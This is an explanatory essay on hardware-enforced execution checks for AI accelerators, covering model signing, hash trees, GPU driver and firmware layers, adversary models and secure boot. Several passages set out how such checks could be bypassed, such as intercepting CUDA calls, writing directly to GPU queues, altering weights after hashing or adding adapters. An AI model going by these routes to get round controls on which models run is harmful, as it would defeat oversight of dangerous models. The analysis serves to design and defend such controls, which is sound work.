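# Hardware-enforced execution checks for AI accelerators

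## What is an execution check on an AI accelerator, and where could one go?

An execution check on an AI accelerator compares a piece of work with an approved reference before the accelerator runs it, and blocks work that does not match. An accelerator is a chip, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), that does the large-scale arithmetic for AI models under the direction of a host computer. The work can be a model's weights (the numbers produced by training), a compiled program or a declared computation. Apple's phones apply this kind of check to ordinary software by running only what Apple has signed. Checks for AI models are newer and exist mostly as proposals and prototypes.

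The simplest version of an execution check appears in a 2026 forum post, *What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?*, which proposes that a GPU refuse to load a model's tensors, the arrays of numbers that hold its weights, unless the model comes with a certificate of compliance with an AI safety standard. The scheme borrows from HTTPS, the system of encrypted web connections, in which certificate authorities vouch for websites and browsers check for the certificate.

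The forum author is concerned about altered open-weight models. A company that serves a closed model from its own machines can screen inputs and outputs and watch for misuse across a long conversation. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without those controls, so the only safeguard left is the caution trained into its weights. Fine-tuning, a short further round of training, can remove that too. Ansari (2026) writes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute of the original training, and that nobody can recall or patch an open-weight model after its release. But every copy still needs hardware to run on, and the forum author wants to put the safeguard there.

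Unlike the certificate check in HTTPS, which the browser's user wants to work, a GPU's check would go against the wishes of the person trying to run the altered model, who may own the GPU. Most of the engineering difficulty comes from this difference.

The author leaves open who would issue the certificates and how anyone would establish that a model is safe, which the author calls a core open problem. As a stand-in for safety, the author suggests checking integrity, which means admitting models as their developers originally published them and refusing modified versions. A machine can test this, but a match shows only that a model is unmodified, not that it is safe. The rule would also shut out researchers and hobbyists who fine-tune models for harmless purposes, so the author would apply it only to dangerously powerful models, for instance those at or above ASL-3, a tier in the risk scale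 of the AI company Anthropic. But if weak models may run without a certificate, the check has to distinguish an unlisted weak model from a disguised strong one, and a list of approved models does not help with that.

The last two questions are where in the GPU's hardware and software the check should go, and why NVIDIA, the dominant maker of AI accelerators, would agree to restrict its own product. On the first, the author suggests CUDA, NVIDIA's closed-source software for driving its GPUs. In the comments under the post, the author reports building a proof of concept on a security feature of AMD's server processors, and considers incentives and industry consensus bigger unknowns than technical feasibility. Technical feasibility is less settled than that, because it depends on which layer holds the check and who is trying to get around it.

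### The tools a check relies on

The comparison logic, the small program or circuit that makes the decision, can work with digests without analyzing the model. A digest is a short fingerprint of data, computed so that any change in the data changes the fingerprint. The holder of a private key can also compute a signature from the data, and anyone with the matching public key can use it to confirm that the key holder approved exactly this data. NVIDIA describes the signing of AI models in these terms, with a valid signature confirming that a model is authentic and unaltered. The check also needs an allowlist of the digests or signing keys it accepts, and it refuses everything else.

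An execution check doesn't help if someone can replace its comparison logic. Engineers therefore assume that one component, called the root of trust, is correct, and derive their trust in all later code from it. On NVIDIA's H100, a data-centre GPU, the root of trust is boot code fixed in the chip, accompanied on some boards by a separate controller. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reports that this code verifies the firmware of a first security processor, which then verifies the firmware of the next processor. This is a secure boot, a start-up sequence in which each stage runs only after the previous one has verified its signature.

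An outsider can learn the result through attestation, a statement, signed with a hardware key, of which code and settings a device has loaded. An H100's attestation report holds 64 records, each with a digest of a measured component, and the verifier compares them with reference values that NVIDIA supplies. Attestation is usually used with a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area whose code and data the rest of the machine cannot read or change. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a version in which the hardware encrypts the protected memory with keys that the host's operating system never holds.

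### The path of one job

Suppose someone runs a language model on a server with an NVIDIA GPU. The job starts in an AI framework such as PyTorch, which reads the weights from disk and works out which operations the model needs. This is the most informative point on the path to the GPU, since the weight file, the layer names and the model's structure are all visible. It is also the least protected, because the user can edit any of the code.

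The framework then calls CUDA, NVIDIA's programming interface for its GPUs. A closed-source library called the user-space driver translates each request into hardware commands. A check at this layer could inspect the requests, the data to copy and the GPU kernels, which are compiled programs that run on the accelerator and are unrelated to an operating system's kernel. NVIDIA writes the library, but it runs inside the user's own process, which gives the user a great deal of control over it. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *VUDA*, demonstrated this for a harmless purpose, which was to let graphics and AI work share a GPU more efficiently. They loaded a small library into the application that intercepted CUDA's requests to the layer below and changed them, without modifying the driver or the GPU kernels.

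Below the library is the kernel driver, the part of the host's operating system that controls the accelerator. One might expect every job to pass through it. In fact the kernel driver mostly does the setting up: it creates the channels through which work will flow and maps the necessary memory. After that the library submits work by itself, as Yan, Karlin and Grant (2026), in *Revealing NVIDIA Closed-Source Driver Command Streams for CPU-GPU Runtime Behavior Insight*, describe:

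1. The library writes a batch of commands into memory that the GPU can read.
2. It adds an entry to a queue, giving the address and length of the batch.
3. It advances the queue's counter and writes the channel's number to a "doorbell", a register on the GPU that signals new work.

No step in this sequence enters the operating system's kernel. Copying data to the GPU works the same way, so model weights can reach the accelerator without passing through the kernel driver's code. Yan and colleagues had to modify the driver to observe this traffic. Their version set a watchpoint on the doorbell when the library requested access to it. Every later write to the doorbell paused the program long enough for them to read out the complete batch. A kernel driver can therefore be built to observe submissions, but doing so interrupts the program at each one.

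The machine's administrator decides which kernel driver runs. NVIDIA publishes the source code for the open version of its driver and explains how users can compile and install their own build. For Blackwell and later GPUs, it supports only the open version.

Cloud servers often also run a hypervisor, software beneath the operating systems that divides one machine into virtual machines and controls their access to devices. The cloud operator, not the customer, controls the hypervisor. Operators commonly assign a whole GPU to one virtual machine, whose driver then works with the GPU directly. The hypervisor determines which customer has which GPU and can ordinarily read the customer's memory, but the commands in that memory are unlabeled bytes. If the customer uses a TEE, the hypervisor cannot read even those bytes. The owner of a private machine can run it without a hypervisor.

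The next component is the bus, the physical link between the host and the GPU, which runs no code of its own. Commands, GPU kernels and weights cross it unencrypted unless the GPU is in confidential mode, and Gu and colleagues assume that whoever controls the host can observe and tamper with the bus. They also note that in ordinary mode an administrator can use it to read and change the GPU's control registers and memory. A check that examines a model only when it loads would therefore miss any later change to the weights in memory.

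The first code on the GPU itself is firmware, which runs on the accelerator's own management processors. NVIDIA's *GSP Firmware* describes how one of them, the GPU System Processor, takes over initialisation and management tasks that the driver used to perform on the host. The firmware files come with the driver and sit on the host's disk. An administrator can delete or replace them, but the GPU verifies NVIDIA's signature before it starts the code, which makes firmware the first layer on the path where NVIDIA keeps control. The firmware receives management traffic from the kernel driver, and Gu and colleagues decoded 1,588 command types in that traffic. Individual jobs appear to bypass the firmware. Yan and colleagues and Xu and colleagues describe the doorbell as waking a hardware unit that fetches the queued commands directly.

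That unit, the GPU's front end, decodes the commands and passes them to the engines that copy data and those that compute. Other circuits then spread the computation across clusters of arithmetic units. NVIDIA fixed this logic in silicon, and every job has to go through it. But at this level a model is a series of addresses, numbers and multiplications, so an approved model looks much like a forbidden one.

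A check could thus easily identify a model only in places that the user or the administrator can rewrite, because the other places carry little that identifies a model. The forum author chose the closed-source CUDA driver, but this is the user-space library, which runs inside the process of the person the check is meant to restrain. The practical candidates below that library are the kernel driver, the hypervisor and the accelerator's firmware. Another is a separate processor placed between the accelerator and the outside world, as in the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee design that Ansari discusses.

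### Three requirements for any placement

Security engineers have had a standard for such choices since 1972. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and feared that one of them would write a program to take it over. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, another program or a device against a list of what that program may do. The study required the mechanism to be tamper-proof, to be invoked every time, and to be small enough that engineers can be sure their analysis and testing of it are complete.

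For an accelerator, the second requirement means that every route to the arithmetic units must pass through the check. Anderson held that any programs exempt from the mechanism become part of the security apparatus and must meet the same standard. Engineers now call all such parts together the trusted computing base, meaning everything that must work correctly for a security claim to hold.

Anderson's example of failure was a Honeywell computer of the time. Its hardware confined each program to its own area of memory, but suspended that restriction whenever the operating system acted on a program's behalf, for instance to read a file, so the check was not always invoked. Even if the operating system counts as the check in those moments, it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse fully, and outsiders had already broken into it several times. The modern kernel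 driver has a similar gap, because it controls the setup of a channel but not the work that then goes through it.

The size requirement deserves more weight than it usually gets, because attack exercises cannot replace analysis. Anderson observed that when testers fail to break into a system, the only safe conclusion is that its security is unknown. A commenter under the 2026 forum post prefers Apple's protections to NVIDIA's, saying that nobody has published a way around Apple's on recent iPhones and that NVIDIA's have had little testing. That is a reasonable basis for the preference, but by Anderson's standard it does not show that either company's protections are sound.

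Anderson also noted that the three requirements assume the machine is physically secure. The Air Force could lock the computer room, and the person at the terminal did not own the building.

### Three adversaries

A remote intruder breaks in over a network to run forbidden work on someone else's accelerator. In this case the owner wants the check to work, and can install updates, watch for odd behaviour and wipe the machine. The intruder starts with limited rights, and is close to the malicious user that Anderson had in mind.

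An administrator with full software rights can do much more, including replacing the kernel driver and the hypervisor. The threat model for NVIDIA's confidential computing, its TEE for GPUs, includes an opponent at least this strong. Gu and colleagues write that this opponent may control the host's boot firmware and operating system, and may try to load different firmware onto the GPU. However, such a person cannot produce NVIDIA's signature. Someone who rents a GPU in the cloud has an administrator's rights inside the virtual machine but none over the hypervisor underneath.

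The third adversary is an owner with physical possession, who can open the case, attach instruments and work unobserved for as long as needed. NVIDIA's design does not cover sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip's package to probe its connections. *One implementation of regulatory GPU restrictions*, a forum proposal from June 2023, concedes that its scheme would not stop an extremely capable opponent who holds both hardware and software. It aims instead to make evasion tedious and large diversions of chips difficult. The certificate proposal must still account for this adversary, because a person who downloads an open-weight model can run it on privately owned GPUs.

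Ansari sorts opponents by their resources instead: commercial firms, well-funded non-state groups and nation states. Ansari argues that even a state with a semiconductor laboratory could not plausibly open and edit thousands of chips one at a time, so hardware need not be perfectly tamper-proof. It should make evasion cost more than compliance for firms and non-state groups, and ensure that tampering by nation states leaves evidence an inspector could find. The argument is convincing for treaties about large training runs, but weaker for the danger in the forum post, because someone who only wants to run one altered model may need just a single server, which no inspector would visit.

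### Verification and enforcement

Proposals in this field often fail to distinguish verification, which gives evidence of what ran, from enforcement, which stops forbidden work from running. Ansari's taxonomy of 20 hardware-level mechanisms separates the two, listing seven mechanisms for monitoring, six for verification and seven for enforcement. Ansari concludes that enforcement built into the chip itself still needs research and development. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) similarly distinguish mechanisms that give outsiders visibility from mechanisms that enforce rules. Their main example of enforcement is offline licensing, under which a chip operates only while it holds a valid licence. An execution check is harder than a simple licence of this kind because it must decide case by case what the chip may run,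 rather than only whether it runs at all.

NVIDIA's confidential mode separates verification from gating. To verify the GPU, a verifier compares its signed report with the reference values. The gate is a "Ready" state, without which the GPU accepts no workloads. A successful attestation does not set this state. According to the documentation of NVIDIA's attestation software, the user or the control plane (the operator's management software) must set it explicitly.

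This arrangement suits a customer who wants to keep data private, since the customer has no reason to ignore a warning about their own data. A regulator who wants to constrain that customer could not rely on it, because the customer decides whether to act on the warning. The report also covers the GPU's firmware and configuration but does not identify the model that the GPU is about to run, which the regulator would need to know.

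## What would the check compare, and what does a match prove?

An execution check would most naturally compare the model's weights, which the developer publishes as a fixed set of files. It could also compare the GPU kernels that process the weights, the container image that holds the surrounding software, or a description of the computation that the user declares in advance. The choice determines who must supply the reference value and how soon that value goes out of date.

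### Model weights

A model's developer can supply the reference value for its weights, and a common format for it has existed since 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. A signing program lists all the model's files, including the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer (which splits text into the units the model works with), and records a digest of each. It then signs this list, called a manifest. The signature goes into a separate file, so the model's own files don't change. To check a copy, the recipient verifies the signature, recomputes the digests and compares them with the manifest.

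The manifest covers all the files because the same weights can behave differently with another configuration or tokenizer. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), warns that separately signed files can become mismatched.

NVIDIA has used this format since March 2025 for all its own models in NGC, its online catalogue. OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025) describes a prototype for Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets. The prototype automatically signs each upload with the identity of the uploader's account and records the signature in a public log. The signature proves which account uploaded the model. Anyone with an account can get one, so an execution check would need a list of accepted signers as well as a valid signature.

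A published set of weights never changes, but new versions appear constantly. Google describes a typical chain in which one team trains a large model, a second fine-tunes it and a third builds it into an application, possibly at three different companies. In its guide, CoSAI asks for a new signature after every fine-tune and every quantisation (storing each weight in fewer bits to save memory). Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, expect a typical operator to verify dozens of variants a day, and also consider a large deployment with 10,000 variants.

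### Kernels, containers and declared computations

NVIDIA ships many GPU kernels precompiled in its libraries and could publish their digests with each release. AI frameworks compile others on the user's machine, often while the job is running, so only the user could supply reference digests for those. A compiled kernel's digest can change with the source code, the compiler version and the type of GPU.

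Checking the kernel also reveals little about the model, since an approved model and a forbidden one can use the same matrix multiplication. But a check on weights still depends on the kernel, because finding approved weights in GPU memory proves nothing if the kernel reads different weights from somewhere else.

A container image packages an application with its libraries and settings. The team that builds the image supplies the reference value, which changes whenever a rebuild alters any file, even for a routine security update. Cosign, a tool from the open-source signing project Sigstore, signs a short structured statement that identifies the image. The host unpacks the image and the GPU never receives it, so only software on the host can compare it with the reference value. Even an approved image can download unapproved weights after it starts.

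To declare a computation, the user states which operations the job will perform and on what data. Each new kind of job needs a different declaration, so nobody can publish a list of acceptable ones in advance, and the check relies instead on a set of rules, such as a limit on total arithmetic. It tests whether the declaration follows those rules and whether the accelerator's actual work matches the declaration.

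### Hashing a 140 GB model

A model with 70 billion parameters, each stored in 2 bytes, has 140 GB of weights. Computing a digest means reading all of them, which takes 70 seconds at an assumed 2 GB per second. That delay is tolerable once, when a server starts, but not before every request.

A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, makes later checks much cheaper. For this model it works as follows:

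1. Split the weights into blocks of 4 MiB (4,194,304 bytes). This gives about 33,400 blocks.
2. Compute a 32-byte digest of each block. These digests are the leaves of the tree.
3. Join neighbouring digests in pairs and compute a digest of each pair, which halves their number. Repeat until one digest, the root, remains.

A tree with 15 levels holds at most 32,768 leaves, so this one needs 16. To prove that one block belongs to the model, someone supplies the block and the neighbouring digest at each level. The digests take up 16 × 32 = 512 bytes. The verifier hashes the block, combines the result with the first neighbour, hashes again, and continues up the tree. If the final value equals the root, the block is genuine. Hashing one block takes about 2 milliseconds at the assumed speed.

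Only the 32-byte root needs protection. The rest of the tree can be stored in ordinary memory, because any change to it leads to the wrong root.

The block size is a compromise. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) uses 8 KiB blocks, which suit a GPU's parallel hardware. For the 140 GB model, this would mean about 17 million leaves, 25 levels and an 800-byte proof, and the leaf digests would take 547 MB instead of about 1 MB. *Structure-Aware Merkle Trees for Tamper-Localizable Dataset and Model Integrity* (2026) proposes one leaf for each named tensor, so that a mismatch identifies the altered part of the model. The signer and the check must divide the weights the same way, because a different division gives a different root.

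A hash tree also helps when a model does not fit on one accelerator. Spoczynski and Melara put the memory of high-end GPUs at 48 to 80 GB, so this model would need at least two. A check inside one GPU would see only part of the weights, but it could verify that part against the root for the whole model. Some hash constructions cannot do this. *PAL\*M* (2026), a system for proving properties of models and datasets, uses a digest that accepts a dataset's records in any order but requires reading all of them. It recommends a hash tree for partial access.

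Hashing on the GPU can shorten the first pass. Spoczynski and Melara of Intel Labs write that it cuts the time for a 100 GB model from minutes to seconds, but they publish no measurements, and the "Performance Results" section of their paper is empty. They also claim less than a millisecond per gigabyte, which would require more than 1,000 GB per second. Their more useful estimate is for ordinary processors, which they expect to take 50 to 100 hours to hash 10,000 models of 50 GB each. That is 1.4 to 2.8 GB per second, consistent with the 2 GB per second assumed above.

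Gan and Ghodsi measured how long it takes to hash a model. Their largest, GPT2-XL, has 1.6 billion parameters and occupied 8.6 GB. An ordinary processor took up to 26 seconds to hash it, depending on the hash function. Their fastest GPU method was 11 to 269 times faster than the processor, depending on the model and hash function. The gain was smaller for SHA-256, the most common function, because modern processors have special instructions for it. With SHA-256, an A100, a data-centre GPU, hashed GPT2-XL 52 times faster than the processor did.

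If that gain held for the 140 GB model, the 70 seconds would fall to about 1.3 seconds. Copying the weights to the GPU would then be the slower step, taking more than 4 seconds at the 32 GB per second that Spoczynski and Melara give for the link. So speed is a weak objection to checking weights when they load.

These measurements are less informative about security. Gan and Ghodsi's system is a Python library that protects users from tampered downloads, and they assume the user running it is honest. A check on that user would have to do the hashing somewhere the user cannot change.

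### Denylists and allowlists

A denylist that refuses any model with a listed digest would fail to stop dangerous models, because even a tiny edit gives a model a new digest that can't be recognised as similar to the old one. Flipping the lowest-order bit of any one of the 70 billion weights produces a model that behaves almost identically but has a new root. Blocking those variants alone would take 70 billion entries, or 2.2 TB of digests, and changing two weights at once would still evade the list.

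This property is useful for an allowlist because every altered copy fails to match. Harmless altered copies fail too, including the fine-tunes that the forum author wanted to spare and copies quantised to fit on a cheaper GPU. Matching individual layers could show that a fine-tune left most of the model unchanged, but not whether the changed layers are harmless.

Listing signing keys rather than digests makes the allowlist shorter and easier to maintain. A developer whose key is listed can sign a new fine-tune, and the check will accept it without an update to the list. But the check will also accept anything else signed with that key, whether by the developer or by anyone who steals it.

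The list must also cover everything else that affects the model's output. A common fine-tuning technique, low-rank adaptation, leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small set of new ones, called an adapter. A check that covered only the original weights would find a match and let the fine-tuned model run. *BadEngram* (2026) studies hidden malicious behaviour in models with a separate memory component. Verifying the memory table alone was not enough there, because the attack left the table unchanged. The paper's verifier therefore rejects added files as well as modified or missing ones.

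Kernels are the hardest case for an allowlist. Red Hat's *Protecting Triton kernel deployments with cryptographic signatures* (2026) illustrates this with Triton, a language and compiler for writing GPU kernels. Triton compiles a kernel when a program first needs it and caches the result on disk. On later runs, it loads the cached copy without checking whether anyone has changed it. Red Hat, a software company, added a signature check to this step.

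Kernels cannot be signed as Triton compiles them. When Triton creates a kernel, it writes the location of each file into an index. Moving the files to a protected place means rewriting that index, which would invalidate the signature. Red Hat therefore runs the program at small scale so that Triton produces the kernels, tests them, copies them to a new location and signs them there. When Red Hat overwrote part of a signed kernel with random data, the program stopped with an error.

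Checking kernels against a signed cache works well for a company that runs the same program on many machines. It suits research less, because a small change to the code can produce a new kernel that nobody has signed. Red Hat's example configuration lets Triton compile any kernel that is missing from the signed cache. This keeps programs running, but the check then rejects only damaged kernels and lets unknown ones run. An execution check would have to turn this option off and accept that programs will be interrupted, or analyse a new kernel's instructions to decide whether it may run.

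Red Hat's check also misses some kernel loads. PyTorch and vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, keep their own caches of compiled kernels from Triton. The check applies only when they first call Triton, so later loads from those caches bypass it.

### Time of check and time of use

A digest describes data at the moment of hashing. If someone can change the data before the accelerator uses it, the match no longer applies. Security engineers call this the gap between time of check and time of use.

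Usually, the host's processor hashes the weights and then copies them to the GPU. Spoczynski and Melara point out that an attacker with access to GPU memory or to the link can alter the weights after they are hashed. They propose hashing on the GPU that will run the model, inside a TEE that covers both the GPU and the host's processor. But this protects the model only if the hashed copy is the one the model uses. The example loader in their paper reads the model file to hash it, then opens the file again to load the weights. Someone who replaced the file between the two reads would pass the check with a different model. Red Hat's kernel check has a similar gap, because it verifies the files and then passes their names to a separate loader.

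CoSAI's guide recommends verifying a model immediately before loading it from disk. The Linux feature *fs-verity*, described in the kernel documentation, goes further. It builds a hash tree for a file, makes the file read-only and checks the data against the tree at every read. If someone replaces the contents after the first check, the next read fails. The protection ends when the weights leave the file system, and it depends on an operating system that the administrator controls.

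Once the weights are in GPU memory, the check either needs a guarantee that nobody can write to them or must measure them again. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) relies on such a guarantee. It hashes the weights once at start-up, inside a TEE, and attaches the same digest to every later answer. The digest shows which weights produced an answer only if the TEE has protected them since start-up.

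Attackers can sometimes change memory they have no permission to write. *GPUHammer* (2025) did this with a program running on the GPU. In tests of about 30 hours per memory bank, it changed eight bits on an NVIDIA A6000 and none on an A100 or an RTX 3080. NVIDIA recommended turning on error correction, which repairs single-bit errors. *GPUThor* (2026) then produced up to 23,500 times as many changes as earlier attacks and showed that error correction is not a secure defence on GPUs with this type of memory. An administrator does not need such an attack because the host can write directly to GPU memory in ordinary mode.

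Repeating the measurement narrows the gap but doesn't close it. Running the 1.3-second hash every minute would take about 2% of the GPU's time and leave the rest of each minute unchecked. A hash tree allows random spot checks that take much less GPU time. If an ordinary fine-tune has changed nearly every block, a single sample will almost certainly detect it. If 1% of the blocks differ, 300 random samples have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. A change confined to one block would usually go undetected.

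*ShadowScope* (Almusaddar, Williams and colleagues, 2025) monitors behaviour instead of data. It records hardware counters, such as the number of instructions and memory accesses, while a trusted kernel runs, then compares later runs with this record. In controlled tests on two NVIDIA GPUs, the software version detected up to 100% of attacks, with false alarms as low as 0%. A proposed hardware version would slow programs by 4.6% on average. The method can catch interference that begins after loading, but it assumes that the attacker is remote and has no special privileges, and that the counters can be trusted. It also needs a reference recording for each kernel, so it has the same difficulty with new kernels as an allowlist.

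### Integrity and safety

If nobody can alter the weights after the check, a match means that the accelerator holds exactly the weights that the signer approved. This relies on a sound hash function, which makes it infeasible to construct different weights with the same root. Whether the weights are safe depends on what the signer did before signing.

The verifier in *BadEngram* accepted the original model and, when given the attacked version, identified exactly the six tensors that the attack had changed. The paper notes that the verifier cannot detect a model that was already malicious when its developer signed it, or one signed after an intrusion into the developer's build system. Google likewise says that model signing depends on trustworthy training infrastructure. CoSAI's guide adds that a signature does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness.

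A signature can cover more than a digest, though. CoSAI's guide distinguishes claims about a model's integrity, how the developer made it, and its properties, such as a score on a particular test. In principle, a regulator could require a statement, signed by an approved evaluator, that a model passed a safety test. The certificates in the 2026 forum proposal would then certify that result. The execution check would still compare only digests and signatures, so if the test missed a dangerous ability, the check would let the model run.

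Even if the test is good, a match on the weights does not limit what people ask the model to do or which tools they connect to it.

### Checks that do not rely on digests

Digests work for data that stays the same, but much of an accelerator's work involves data that changes. Training changes the weights at every step, so there is no approved final value to compare them with. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes four ways a separate processor attached to an accelerator could check such work.

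**Logging and auditing.** The device takes snapshots of the accelerator's memory at random times and stores their digests in secure hardware. In a later audit, the developer hands over the full snapshots and the code and data that explain how one led to the next. The digests prevent the developer from substituting invented snapshots. This method provides verification but no enforcement. It is fairly simple to build, but an audit exposes trade secrets and takes skilled engineers a long time. To limit the exposure, the developer could keep the logs unless an incident occurs, as with an aircraft's flight recorder.

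**Automated scanning.** Software classifies jobs by measurements such as power consumption, memory use and traffic between accelerators. Developers do not have to change their programs or reveal them to outsiders, but the classifier will miss some forbidden jobs and flag some permitted ones. Someone who does not mind being caught could keep modifying a forbidden job until it passed. Petrie and Aarne think scanning would work better against people who want to avoid detection, provided the classifier stays secret, because those people would not know whether their disguise was good enough. Regulators could also run improved classifiers on old logs. But an international agreement might rule out this secrecy if the parties insist on inspecting the mechanism.

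**Declared compute graphs.** The developer describes the job as a graph of basic operations, such as matrix multiplications and data transfers. A static declaration covers the entire job, so the device can refuse the job before it starts. This suits jobs with fixed steps, such as running an ordinary neural network a set number of times, but not mixture-of-experts models, which choose which parts of the network to use based on the data.

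A dynamic declaration avoids this limitation by reporting each operation as it happens. The device records the operations and periodically checks that the resulting graph follows the rules. It also recomputes randomly chosen parts of the results to catch false reports. Enforcement is weaker because some of the work will have run before the device finds a violation.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that an accelerator runs 10 kernels a second and that each takes 1 KB to describe. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators would then produce 1 GB of records per second, and a cluster of a million 10 GB, too much for one device to store. The estimate of 10 kernels looks low for language models. A model with 80 layers that uses five kernels per layer and generates 20 tokens (word fragments) a second would run 8,000 kernels a second. The records would be repetitive and easy to compress, but the device would have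 to process them as fast as they arrive. Petrie and Aarne do not consider this approach ready for use, but they recommend it for ambitious research because it reveals less than an audit and is harder to deceive than a scanner.

*TensorCommitments* (2026) addresses the related problem of how a customer can tell whether a remote server ran the promised model or a cheaper one. The server returns its answer with a commitment, a short value that fixes the model's intermediate results so that the server cannot change them later. The customer can then check the work without running the model. Verification took about 12 milliseconds with the paper's own tree structure and 17 seconds with a hash tree that had 64 branches at each node. This method also verifies work after it is done, so it cannot replace a check that refuses work in advance.

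A **restricted programming interface** lets developers reach the accelerator only through a framework with a limited set of functions. The framework might require the model's size as an input, which makes a size limit easy to apply, or leave out functions that a forbidden job would need. This avoids the false alarms of a scanner, but developers have to rewrite their programs to fit. Adapting an existing framework such as PyTorch would take less work, although its code was not written to withstand attack. The restriction fails if users can bypass the framework, as they can on today's NVIDIA GPUs by writing directly to the GPU's queue. A lower layer would therefore have to block any work that the framework did not send.

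## What can read-only memory guarantee, and what does permanence cost?

The most direct way to stop someone from replacing an execution check's comparison logic is to store that logic in memory that nobody can rewrite. But manufacturers also use the label "read-only" for some memory that a person with the right access can easily rewrite.

### Masks, fuses and locked flash

The most permanent kind of read-only memory is mask ROM. A chip factory prints each layer of a chip through a patterned plate called a mask, and the memory's contents are part of the pattern. Changing one instruction requires a new mask, which affects only chips made afterwards. Neither an administrator nor the manufacturer can alter a chip that has left the factory. An owner with a semiconductor laboratory could try to rewire one, but Ansari considers that kind of work implausible across thousands of chips.

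One-time-programmable fuses hold values that the manufacturer wants to set chip by chip, such as the digest of a public key. A fuse normally starts as 0, and a pulse of current turns it into a permanent 1. The manufacturer burns most of them before sale, but anyone who later gains access to the programming circuit can burn more. Designers therefore prefer encodings in which extra 1s can only make the chip's checks stricter or the chip unusable.

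The boot code specification for CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, an open-source root of trust that companies can build into larger chips, mostly follows this principle. An extra 1 in the version counter makes the chip refuse more firmware, and an extra 1 in the key digest leaves a value that matches no known key. But burning one of the fuses turns off rollback protection, so the manufacturer has to block access to that fuse before sale. The boot code also includes the fuse's state in the measurements used for attestation, so a verifier could notice the change.

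Flash memory is rewritable. Software can lock part of it, but the lock typically lasts only until the next restart, and code that runs before the lock is set can change the contents. OpenTitan's *Secure Boot*, which documents another open root of trust, describes a boot stage called ROM_EXT as read-only memory. Yet the "Silicon Creator", the company that set up the chip at manufacture, can replace this stage with a newly signed version. Before ROM_EXT starts the owner's code, it sets the memory protection so that this code cannot overwrite ROM_EXT. On boards with a separate flash chip, a person with the right equipment can rewrite the flash despite the lock, but the signature check at the next start keeps the altered code from running.

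A single product can use all of these memories. The processor described in Microchip's *Boot ROM* has 64 KB of ROM for the secure boot code, fuses for the keys, and flash for the program that the boot code authenticates.

### A secure boot, step by step

When the power comes on, version 2.1 of Caliptra's ROM does the following:

1. It clears its working memory and tests its cryptographic functions against known answers.
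2. It receives a bundle containing the firmware, public keys and signatures. It computes a 48-byte digest of the manufacturer's key list and compares it with the digest in the fuses.
3. It confirms that the keys in use are on that list and that no revocation fuse has disabled them. It compares the owner's keys with a separate owner digest.
4. It verifies four signatures on the bundle's header, two from the manufacturer and two from the owner.
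5. It checks the table of contents against a digest in the header. The table gives the version number and the digest of each program. The ROM refuses any version below the fused counter and then checks the programs themselves.
6. It locks the memory that holds the verified code and starts the first program.

If any of these checks fails, the boot stops. The fuses hold a 48-byte digest, which is enough to verify up to eight manufacturer keys, four for each of two signature algorithms. Storing the full keys would take 10,752 bytes. The keys can instead ship with the firmware in ordinary storage, because any change to them would change the digest.

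The version check stops an attacker from reinstalling an old release that has a known flaw but still carries a valid signature. Caliptra sets aside 128 fuses for the version counter. If each increase burns one fuse, monthly increases would use them up in less than 11 years, so the manufacturer should increase the counter only for releases that fix a security flaw.

Caliptra also ties its encryption keys to the version number. It derives each version's key from the key of the next higher version with a one-way function. Firmware at version 7 can compute the keys for version 7 and below but not for version 8, so it cannot decrypt data that version 8 stored.

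These mechanisms control which firmware starts, but they do not examine the models that the firmware handles later. Caliptra does not even repeat the firmware check after a warm reset, which restarts the processor but preserves the contents of its memory. What Caliptra can enforce also depends on how a designer builds it into a chip. Slides by CHIPS Alliance (2025) show an arrangement in which the larger chip's own root of trust starts at the same time as Caliptra and sends measurements to Caliptra to record. This arrangement provides verification, but for enforcement the larger chip would have to wait for approval before it runs anything.

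### What belongs in fixed memory

An execution check could extend this chain by two links. The ROM verifies the accelerator's firmware, which contains the comparison logic. The firmware then verifies the signature on an allowlist and looks for the model's digest in it. Only the code that starts the chain by verifying signatures, and the digest of the keys it accepts, need permanent memory.

The allowlist should not be stored in read-only memory. Digests for the 10,000 model variants that Spoczynski and Melara consider would take up 320 KB, five times the ROM in Microchip's processor. A list of signing keys would be much smaller, but any list has to change as developers publish and withdraw models. A chip with a list of model digests in mask ROM would block every model released after the chip was made.

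The case for putting the comparison logic in ROM is less clear. Comparing two digests takes only a few lines of code, and in ROM not even the manufacturer could change them. But the logic also depends on how a model's files are laid out, how the signer divided the weights into blocks and which extra files, such as adapters, it should refuse. These conventions are recent and still changing, and an error in ROM would last as long as the chip. It seems safer to put only the verifier in ROM and keep the comparison logic in signed firmware, although anyone who can sign the firmware could then remove the check.

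A changeable allowlist needs its own rollback protection, because an old list's signature stays valid after the publisher withdraws a model. The chip can reject old lists by keeping a counter of the latest version, but fuses are a poor way to store that counter. If each new list used one fuse and a new list came out every day, a chip with 128 fuses would run out in about four months, so the counter needs protected memory that the chip can rewrite.

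Even then, an owner could keep using the old list by never installing the new one. An expiry date on each list would force the update if the chip has a clock that the owner cannot set back. Petrie and Aarne include accurate timekeeping among the requirements for their guarantee hardware.

Signing the list and the firmware with separate keys would limit the damage if someone stole one key. A thief with the list's key could approve a forbidden model but could not remove the comparison logic. *Governable AI* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) proposes this division for a module that checks an AI system's commands before they reach a machine such as a car. One offline terminal signs the module and another signs the rules it applies, and both stay switched off between signings. This separation lets policymakers change the rules without help from engineers.

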